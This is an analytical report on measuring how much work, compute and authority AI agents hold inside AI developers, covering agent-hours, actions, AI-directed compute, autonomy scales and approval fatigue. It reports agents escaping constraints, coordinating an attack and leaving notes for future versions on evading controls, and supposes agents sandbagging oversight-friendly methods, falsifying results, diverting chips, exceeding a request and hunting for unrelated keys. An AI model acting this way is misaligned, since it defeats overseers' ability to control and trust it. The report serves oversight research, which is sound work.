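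The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on prices. If a developer cuts a model's price by 80 per cent and its staff keep using $2,400 worth a day, they are using five times as many tokens. A safety limit in dollars would loosen with every price cut, and it would tighten whenever the company moved its staff to a more expensive model, even if the agents did the same work.

It can also be hard to tell why spending has changed. OpenAI's chart of median spending rises from about $150 a day in June to roughly $600 in late August, with most of the increase after late July. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the chart and wondered what had caused the increase. Researchers could have started more agents, let them run for longer, or switched to a more expensive model.

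Between mid-August and October, spending rose about fourfold at the median and 3.3-fold at the 90th percentile, while agent-hours rose about 2.6-fold if researchers work a five-day week. The average agent-hour therefore probably became more expensive, through higher prices, more tokens per hour, or both. This comparison is rough because the spending figures are a median and a 90th percentile, while the agent-hours figure is an average.

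A median is also the wrong statistic for estimating total risk. If a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day in October and another 40 per cent used at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260, a third above the median. The top tenth could increase their use tenfold without changing the median, but the expected number of accidents would rise with total use.

### Actions

An action is a step an agent takes outside its own reasoning, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic can count these because an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*.

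Each action is a separate opportunity to do harm, and the number of actions doesn't depend on how fast or expensive the model is. Counting actions also works well when an agent delegates to sub-agents, because the total is the same however the agent divides the work.

Sessions or instructions would be easier to count, but the amount of work in each varies much more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that the agent did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. An expert's instruction could therefore set off many more actions than a beginner's.

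Actions differ enormously in importance, but reading a calendar and deleting a database each count as one. The count also depends on how the agent's tools work. An agent that deletes a thousand files one at a time takes a thousand actions, while one that writes a short script to delete them all may take two. A developer could lower its total just by giving agents tools that do more in each step.

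### From instances to actions

Anthropic's figures allow a conversion from instances to agent-hours to actions under three assumptions: that 30,000 agents were running throughout the month, that those agents made all of the billion decisions, and that each decision was one action.

1. 30,000 agents × 24 hours = 720,000 agent-hours a day.
2. 720,000 × 31 days = 22.3 million agent-hours in August.
3. 1 billion actions ÷ 22.3 million agent-hours = about 45 actions per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds.

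If the monitor blocked one action in 47,000, it blocked about 21,000 in the month, or one for every 1,050 agent-hours. That is nearly a hundred times the rate of harmful attempts in the earlier example of a 30,000-agent fleet, but the two rates are not comparable. Some blocked actions would have been false alarms or trivial, and the monitor may have missed some harmful ones.

Changing only the first assumption lowers the total. If Anthropic's engineers start most of their agents in the morning, and the 30,000 agents run for ten hours on each of August's 21 weekdays and at no other time, the total falls to 6.3 million agent-hours. The monitor counted actions directly, so their number stays the same, and each agent would have taken about 159 an hour. The monitor would have blocked one action for every 300 agent-hours.

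If the company plans to add 10,000 agents that run day and night, the first estimate gives 10.8 million more actions a day for the monitor to check, and the second gives 38 million. The forecasts differ by a factor of 3.5 because of one assumption about working hours, which the company could replace with a measurement from its own logs.

The second assumption could also be wrong. If the monitor also checks agents on Anthropic's other platforms, some of the billion decisions came from agents outside the 30,000, and the true rate per agent-hour is lower than either estimate.

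A faster model would change the result even if every assumption held. At three times the speed, the same 30,000 agents would take about 97 million actions a day, up from 32 million, but the counts of instances and agent-hours would stay the same. If the monitor blocked the same share of actions, staff would have to deal with about 2,060 blocked actions a day, up from 690.

### Choosing a unit

The peak number of instances is the most useful measure for coordinated action. A thousand agents running together for one hour use as many agent-hours as one agent running for a thousand hours, but only the group can divide an attack among its members or produce more alerts than the staff can read. The attack on Hugging Face was one example of coordinated action, and Fortune (2026) reports that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki.

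The peak count should include all agents that could communicate with each other. Ten groups of 3,000 are less dangerous than one group of 30,000 if the barriers between the groups hold, but in July the barriers failed. Agents can also coordinate without running at the same time by leaving messages for later agents, so a low peak doesn't rule out coordination among agents that share files or a message board. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message two months before the attack.

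Agent-hours are a suitable unit for counting accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, because accidents build up with running time. The formula for expected events also already uses a rate per agent-hour. A developer has to re-estimate that rate for each new model, because a faster model has more chances to make a mistake in an hour.

To compare models of different speeds, a developer should count actions. Suppose an old model takes 45 actions an hour and causes one accident per 100,000 agent-hours, while its replacement takes 135 actions an hour and causes one per 50,000. The new model causes twice as many accidents per agent-hour, but it averages 6.75 million actions per accident, compared with 4.5 million for the old one. If both need the same number of actions for a job, the new model will cause a third fewer accidents over the same amount of work. It will cause twice as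 many if the company runs its agents for as many hours as before, so the developer needs to know both the accident rate per action and how many actions it expects the agents to take.

Tokens and spending are less suitable for setting limits, but billing records make them an easy way to check the other counts. If a team's spending triples in a month while its reported agent-hours stay level, it may have switched to a more expensive model, or it may be running uncounted agents.

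## How much of a developer's compute and research AI directs

Counts of agent-hours and actions leave out the computing power that agents control. An agent can start a training run with one short command, and the run may occupy 1,000 chips for a week. The company's logs would show a single action and perhaps a minute of running time, but if the agent picked the wrong experiment, it would waste the whole week of computing.

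### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for research in a given week. Its coding agents run on 500 of them and start training runs, experiments and tests that occupy another 6,000. People start the jobs on the remaining 3,500. Researchers choose most of the agents' jobs in advance, so the agents only prepare the settings and start them, but on 1,500 of the 6,000 chips the agents choose the experiments themselves. The company also completes 200 research tasks that week, and agents carry out 40 of them from start to finish while a person supervises.

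| Quantity | Amount in the example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that runs agents | 500 of 10,000 chips | 5% |
| Compute on jobs that agents launch | 6,000 of 10,000 chips | 60% |
| AI-directed compute (agents decide its use) | 1,500 of 10,000 chips | 15% |
| Research work that agents lead | 40 of 200 tasks | 20% |

Each share can change while the others stay the same. A more efficient model might need only 250 chips to run the same agents, which would still launch jobs on 6,000 chips. If the company required a person to approve every experiment, AI-directed compute would officially fall to zero, even though an engineer who approves forty experiments in an hour makes little of the decision about each one.

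Agents can also direct compute without launching anything. If a researcher asks an agent which of ten experiments to run and always takes its advice, the agent decides how the company uses that compute, even though the researcher starts the job. This makes AI-directed compute the hardest of the four to measure, because job logs record who started a run but usually not who or what suggested it.

The percentage also depends on which chips are counted in the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving its users. If the company in the example had another 10,000 chips for serving customers, it could include them in the total and truthfully report that agents launch jobs on 30 per cent of its compute instead of 60.

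### Why this share matters for misalignment

An agent that works on AI research can affect the next model, and perhaps the software that will monitor it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods, one of which makes models easier to oversee. The agent could run that method with poor settings and report that it performed badly. The researcher would then choose the other method for what looked like good reasons, and every copy of the next model would be harder to oversee as a result.

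Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes sabotage of this kind, in which a model alters a few numbers, hides inconvenient results or leads researchers into dead ends. Such small acts are hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. According to the article, a model is more likely to commit this sabotage as a side effect of trying too hard to follow instructions than out of hostility. For example, it might reduce oversight because interruptions stop it from finishing its task. The article also cites a Reuters report that a model used inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

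Agents that control many jobs could also hide a diversion of compute more easily. If people started every job in the example, a job started by an agent would be easy to notice. But if agents already run jobs on 6,000 chips, a diversion of 60 is only 1 per cent of them and could easily be missed among failed and repeated runs. Since the fleet of agents runs on 500 chips, those 60 could support 12 per cent more agents, none of which would appear in the company's count.

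A developer's chips may shift to different work with little change in the total number in use. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that fall and implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers seem to have moved the work themselves, for legitimate reasons, but anyone who watched only the total would have missed the shift. To detect a diversion of chips, a developer needs to know what each job is for.

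### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. This appears to measure the compute that runs agents, so it doesn't show how much compute those agents then direct to other jobs.

The size of the share is also unclear. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. An increase from 0.01 to 1 per cent would fit the description, and so would one from 0.5 to 50 per cent. The article doesn't specify whether this is a share of OpenAI's research compute or of all its compute.

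The absolute amount of compute used for internal coding probably rose more than a hundredfold, because OpenAI's total compute was growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the total quadrupled in 2025. If that pace continued, the total doubled in six months and the compute used for internal coding rose about 200-fold. This is strong evidence that agents were doing far more work, but only indirect evidence that they were making more of the decisions.

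### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring delegation by estimating how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (tracking a run's progress, not watching agents for misbehaviour), 35 per cent of those that involved launching runs, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds success rates of 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which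 models train and take tests. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the increases since March don't measure ability alone.

None of these rates measures the share of work that agents do. Suppose a company launches 1,000 training runs, and agents succeed at 35 per cent of those they are given. They launch 315 without help if the company gives them 900, but only 35 if it gives them 100. Their control over the company's compute is very different in the two cases, although their success rate is the same.

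A low success rate provides some protection, because people have to step in and can see what the agent has done. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. These interventions should become rarer as agents improve, and the company would then lose some unplanned oversight even if it granted no new permissions.

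Sceptics read the same data as evidence that agents remain quite limited. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts OpenAI's figure at about a thirty-third of what benchmark trends suggest. His estimates are a serious objection to forecasts that agents will soon carry out months of research alone. They are less reassuring about how much compute agents could direct, since launching a run that occupies thousands of chips might take a person only a few minutes.

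There is less evidence on who decides what to research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction through August. But token counts are a poor measure of decisions, because an agent might write 50,000 tokens of code for a minor experiment and decide how to use half the cluster in one sentence.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that this changed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.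 Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that AI can begin to influence the direction of research through conversations that job logs would not record.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

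Anthropic has tried to measure the share of research that AI leads. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution itself.

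Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company arrived at these figures:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
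2. It grouped them into 542 kinds of task at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

Claude therefore rates its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of a standard method. Claude might give AI too much credit, because agents leave full written records and engineers often don't. But if a high score brought restrictions, a misaligned model would have a reason to give itself too little credit, and the company would have a reason not to notice.

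People could check Claude's ratings on a random sample of tasks. With 400 tasks, the sampling error on a share of 26 per cent would be about 4 percentage points either way. The check would also show whether people and Claude draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in the same place. If people moved a fifth of the "leads" work down a level, the index would fall from 26 to 21 per cent.

The line between AL3 and AL4 matters because most of the work was just below it. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and 26 per cent was at AL4, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. If staff supervised half of that work a little less closely, the index would jump to 58 per cent, even with the same model. A sudden rise would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing what had changed.

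The index measures work, not compute. An agent could lead the writing of a hundred progress updates while a person decided on the one training run that used most of the cluster. Anthropic has also published figures that give a rough indication of how much of its compute AI drives. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's AI research compute, and about 12 per cent of the compute for "AI-driven" research. If AI-driven research is part of the total, it can't have used much more than half, because 12 per cent of half the total would already account for all the compute used for safety.

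This is only a rough limit, since Anthropic rounded the shares and calls them conservative estimates. The term "AI-driven" is also ambiguous, since it could cover the compute that runs agents, the compute used by the jobs they launch, or both. Still, Anthropic seems to sort its compute by whether AI drives the work, and a developer would need such records to measure AI-directed compute.

### Speed without delegation

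Existing thresholds for AI research focus on how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic's, for example, is reached when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out how close the company was. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, enough to raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

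Very little of this research was autonomous. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR they used AI mainly as an assistant. A simple calculation supports this. If research steps happen one after another, and AI instantly finishes the steps that used to take a share *f* of the time, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, which would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. Even allowing for further delegation by October, much of the gain probably came from tasks that people still directed closely. The calculation treats the index as a share of time, which it may not be, and leaves out experiments that agents run in parallel.

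By the same formula, large gains on individual tasks produce smaller gains overall. To double the pace, AI would have to take over all of the work that fills half of the time. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The amount of code merged is a similarly unreliable measure. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's effective output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

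### Delegation without speed

AI can also do a lot of the work without making it faster. In an early-2025 experiment that METR (2026) describes, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Those who took part in a later study were an estimated 18 per cent faster with it, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR thinks the true gain may be larger, because the study lost some of the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. The early result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it shows that people may keep using AI when it slows them down.

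AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more extreme case. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing, and six days. The agents had almost complete control of the research, choosing their own experiments and writing up the results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. These reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly abandoned those ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have affected their judgement.

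A company that ran its whole laboratory this way would be far from doubling its rate of progress, but its agents would have ample opportunity to falsify experiments or divert chips. An acceleration threshold would miss this danger, while a company that doubled its pace using closely supervised assistants would stay within a limit on delegation. Faster progress is dangerous too, because it leaves less time for checking. A company that releases a model every three months instead of every six has half as long to find problems in one model before releasing the next.

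Acceleration is also hard to establish in time. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning line. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company had written in the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, that it believed, with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

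METR had unusually good access to the company's data but could not settle whether progress had doubled, because its confidence interval includes 2. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. A developer could count the chips on agent-launched jobs every week without having to resolve that dispute, but it would still have to judge which of those jobs the agents had chosen.

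### Mandatory indicators

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Its two reports on research acceleration show what such disclosures could contain. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and suggests that other companies do the same.

Such a law would first have to define "recursive self-improvement". OpenAI uses the term for AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which is already happening at Anthropic. Anthropic uses it for a model that builds its successor with full autonomy, which has not happened. If the law left the term undefined, one company could report that its AI development is speeding up, another could report that it is delegating more of the work to AI, and both would have complied.

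Published figures let outsiders test a company's claims. Naam could challenge popular forecasts because OpenAI had released success rates by task length, and he criticises Anthropic for not publishing similarly detailed data. But companies choose what to disclose. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

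METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The share of compute that AI directs might be easier to publish. A company could report that agents choose the jobs on 15 per cent of its research chips without telling rivals much about what those jobs are.

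If a company only had to report how much of its compute AI directs, it could carry on as before whatever the figure. If the share rose from 15 to 45 per cent in three months, the company would only have to publish the change. A threshold of 30 per cent would require it to act when the share reached that level, perhaps by having people approve every large job until it had better monitoring. Nobody yet has the evidence to justify 30 per cent over 20 or 50. A few years of comparable reports could help to supply it, which is a good reason to start with reporting, but the share may rise a long way in the meantime.

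Anthropic has also adopted a rule that does not require measuring the share. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. To check compliance, an outside evaluator would need to know which model launched each job and what the job was for, but an agent may have written the job's description.

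## Measuring permissions and delegated authority

Besides controlling compute, an agent may have the authority to read private files, spend money, publish code or start other agents, with or without a person approving each step. These other powers are harder to measure than hours or chips because they differ in kind.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, group the outside conditions that make an AI system more or less dangerous under three headings:

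- Deployment context is the combination of where an AI system works and what job it does there. An AI that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps to aim its weapons work in the same place, but only the second has a high-stakes job.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system's surroundings offer, such as an internet connection or a program that runs code.
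- Permissions determine which of those opportunities the system may use.

Stix and colleagues class AI research as a high-stakes context, along with the military and critical infrastructure, because a malfunction there could do severe damage and spread before anyone could respond. A coding agent that repairs failing tests in the software an AI company uses to schedule training runs would therefore be working in a high-stakes context, whereas the same agent repairing tests for a bakery's website would be working in an ordinary one.

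At the AI company, the agent runs on an engineer's laptop. Its affordances are a command line, the company's code, the internal network and a file the engineer left on the disk, which contains passwords for the training cluster. Its permissions are narrower. It may edit one project and run the tests, but it must ask before merging a change into the version everyone uses, and it may not use the passwords.

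The password file shows why a developer should record affordances separately from permissions. If the ban on using the passwords is only a line in the agent's instructions, an agent that ignores the line can log in to the cluster. The engineer can prevent this by deleting the file. An agent may also have permission to start training runs but be unable to do so because it has no connection to the cluster.

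Stix and colleagues advise developers to remove every affordance and permission that the task doesn't require, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege. Their example is an AI that manages someone's email. They would remove its internet access, which it doesn't need to answer messages, and its permission to delete messages, because archiving also clears the inbox. Access to the user's files would let the AI attach any document to a message, so they suggest limiting that access to one folder or having the user approve each message. The AI could also be allowed to see which hours in the calendar are free but not what the appointments are.

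### Why act on access first

Stix and colleagues think a framework based on capabilities would be ideal, but that policymakers could not yet use one for loss of control. Researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need to escape human control, including whether it would need to be able to copy itself. They also don't know how advanced each ability would have to be, or how several moderate abilities might combine. Developers' thresholds for AI research also differed in 2025. Anthropic's first was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress.

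An engineer can delete a password file without settling any of these questions. But restrictions make an agent less useful, and Stix and colleagues add that a much more capable AI might persuade people to grant it more access, or bypass the restrictions itself. Whether a restriction holds therefore depends partly on the AI's abilities, which are hard to measure. Stix and colleagues offer their framework as a complement to work on capabilities.

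### The parts of an agent's authority

To compare one deployment with another, a developer needs a more detailed record. Authority has at least eight parts that a company could write down:

| Part of authority | What to record | The coding agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reachable | Each machine, database and service it can connect to | Laptop, code store, training cluster |
| Read or write access | Whether it can view or change the data on each system | Reads all code, changes one project |
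| Credentials | Each password or key within its reach, and what it opens | Engineer's code-store login, cluster passwords |
| Money and compute | The most it can commit without approval | No money, test jobs of up to 8 chips for an hour |
| Network access | Where it can send data and receive it from | Internal network, one public site for software packages |
| Starting other agents | How many, and with what rights | Up to five, with the same rights as itself |
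| Reversibility | Which of its actions nobody could undo | None in its own project, but it could delete saved models on the cluster |
| Approval | Which actions wait for a person, and how many a day | Merging changes, about three a day |

The last row determines how much of what the other rows list is delegated authority. The agent's permission scope includes merging changes, but a person decides each time, so the agent has no delegated authority to merge them.

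Some entries change with time. An engineer can undo a bad edit to the training code in seconds if no training run has used it yet, but after that, the company may have to discard the model.

People also give instructions without deciding exactly what they authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

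### Where an ordered scale works and where it fails

A company could score each part from 0 to 3. For network access, level 0 could mean no connection, level 1 reading from approved sites, level 2 reading from any site, and level 3 also sending data anywhere. Each level includes the powers of the one below, so the order is clear. For approval, the levels could run from a person approving every action to a person approving none.

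One agent clearly has more authority than another if it is at least as high on all eight scales and higher on at least one. If it is higher on some and lower on others, the scales don't rank the pair. With four levels per scale, the chance that one random level is at least as high as another is 10/16, so the chance that one of two random agents matches or exceeds the other on all eight scales is about 2 × (10/16)⁸, or 5 per cent. Real agents would be easier to rank, since a company that trusts an agent with one power will often grant it others, but many pairs would remain unranked.

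Suppose one agent has internet access and another can change the training code. The first could publish company secrets or attack other organisations within minutes, though outsiders might notice. The second could affect every copy of the next model, perhaps without anyone noticing for months, but engineers could review its changes before a training run used them. Measuring their permissions more precisely wouldn't settle which agent is riskier. A company would restrict the first more tightly if it mainly feared an escape, and the second if it mainly feared sabotage.

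Adding up the levels would hide this disagreement and could also misrank agents. An agent at level 1 on all eight scales would score 8, while an agent that could rewrite the training code without approval might score only 7, with level 3 for write access, level 3 for approval and level 1 for systems reachable. A total also ignores combinations. For example, an agent can leak passwords only if it can both read them and connect to an outside network. A developer should therefore keep all eight entries and note which combinations are dangerous.

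### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have long ranked one of these parts, the role that a person plays. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such rankings to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. It adopts a newer scale of five levels, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level takes its name from the user's role, and the coding agent could work at any of them:

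1. Operator: the engineer plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests code on request.
2. Collaborator: the engineer and the agent share the planning and the work, and the engineer can take over at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the engineer for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the engineer only when it is stuck or needs approval for a risky step.
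5. Observer: the agent makes all the decisions, and the engineer monitors it.

The names can be misleading because two scales can use the same name for opposite roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, also includes a scale whose levels name the AI's role. Level 2, "consultant", describes an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human and the agent is in charge.

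Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can set a capable model to any level. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that works all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, so it would rank near the top of the scale despite being almost harmless. A level 3 agent with the cluster passwords could do far more damage, so the autonomy level can't substitute for the other seven parts.

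The scale is also limited as a measure of human oversight because Feng and colleagues count an AI that makes a request as a user. A sub-agent that follows another agent's every instruction would therefore be at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, even if no person had seen any of its work.

### How much autonomy people grant

A developer can also measure how much freedom people give agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes data from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. It also covers interactive use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, including samples of 500,000 sessions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

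Most unattended work was brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat after mid-January as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each new release if better models were the only cause. Users seem to have given Claude longer tasks as they came to trust it, which is some evidence that autonomy can grow without a change in capability.

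Like agent-hours, turn length depends on the model's speed. Data from interactive sessions also exclude agents that run without a user present, so the longest unattended runs are probably missing.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Interruption is a weaker safeguard than approval against quick, permanent mistakes, because the user may react only after the agent has deleted a file.

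Among the customers' tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent). Claude judged each call from its context. Staff checks found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

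About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If Anthropic's own agents had the same rate and took 45 actions an hour, as the earlier estimate suggests, each would take an irreversible action about every three hours. Running around the clock, 30,000 agents would take about 260,000 irreversible actions a day, though most of these might be harmless emails.

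Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but the results support recording autonomy and potential harm separately.

### When approval becomes a formality

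A company could require approval for every action and still have little real oversight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

An experiment by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

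These results suggest that having ten engineers approve every command is less safe than it looked. Suppose the model's fault shows each engineer the same dangerous command once, and they catch it as often as the testers did. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one refuses, so the company would probably learn of the fault. But on average, more than eight of the ten commands would still run. Late in a long session, the chance that at least one engineer refuses would be only 40 per cent.

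Real engineers might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had little to lose. The testers who saw 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. And Anthropic published the results to promote an alternative to manual approval called "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the experiment, including all but six of those the testers caught. Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that 11 per cent of the commands still got past the classifier. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

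Anthropic's earlier tests of the classifier included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

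Auto mode also complicates the autonomy scale. Switching to it from manual approval gives the agent more autonomy, but in this experiment the switch would have stopped far more dangerous commands. A developer that recorded only how often people approve commands would miss the new safeguard.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about style or preference, but a person who reads one plan may exercise more control than one who clicks through forty commands. A developer could test this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and recording how many its staff refuse.

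By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking for permission. Anthropic puts the share who allow any command at 5 per cent, and says another 43 per cent have rules that amount to nearly the same thing. A typical one allows anything that runs through Python, a programming language. Such a rule covers only one program, but a Python script can delete files, read passwords or contact other machines. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission requests.

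### Inherited rights

An agent that runs under its user's login has all of that user's rights, whatever its task. The engineer in the example needs access to the training cluster, but the agent doesn't need it to repair a test. If the agent works through the engineer's account, the cluster can't distinguish the agent's requests from the engineer's. The same agent would have little authority if an intern started it and a great deal if the head of infrastructure did. The company could avoid this by giving the agent its own account with only the rights the task requires.

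Agents sometimes use access that nobody meant them to have. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task. It searched settings and configuration files for other keys instead of asking for help. Such a key may belong to a different job and open systems unrelated to the agent's task.

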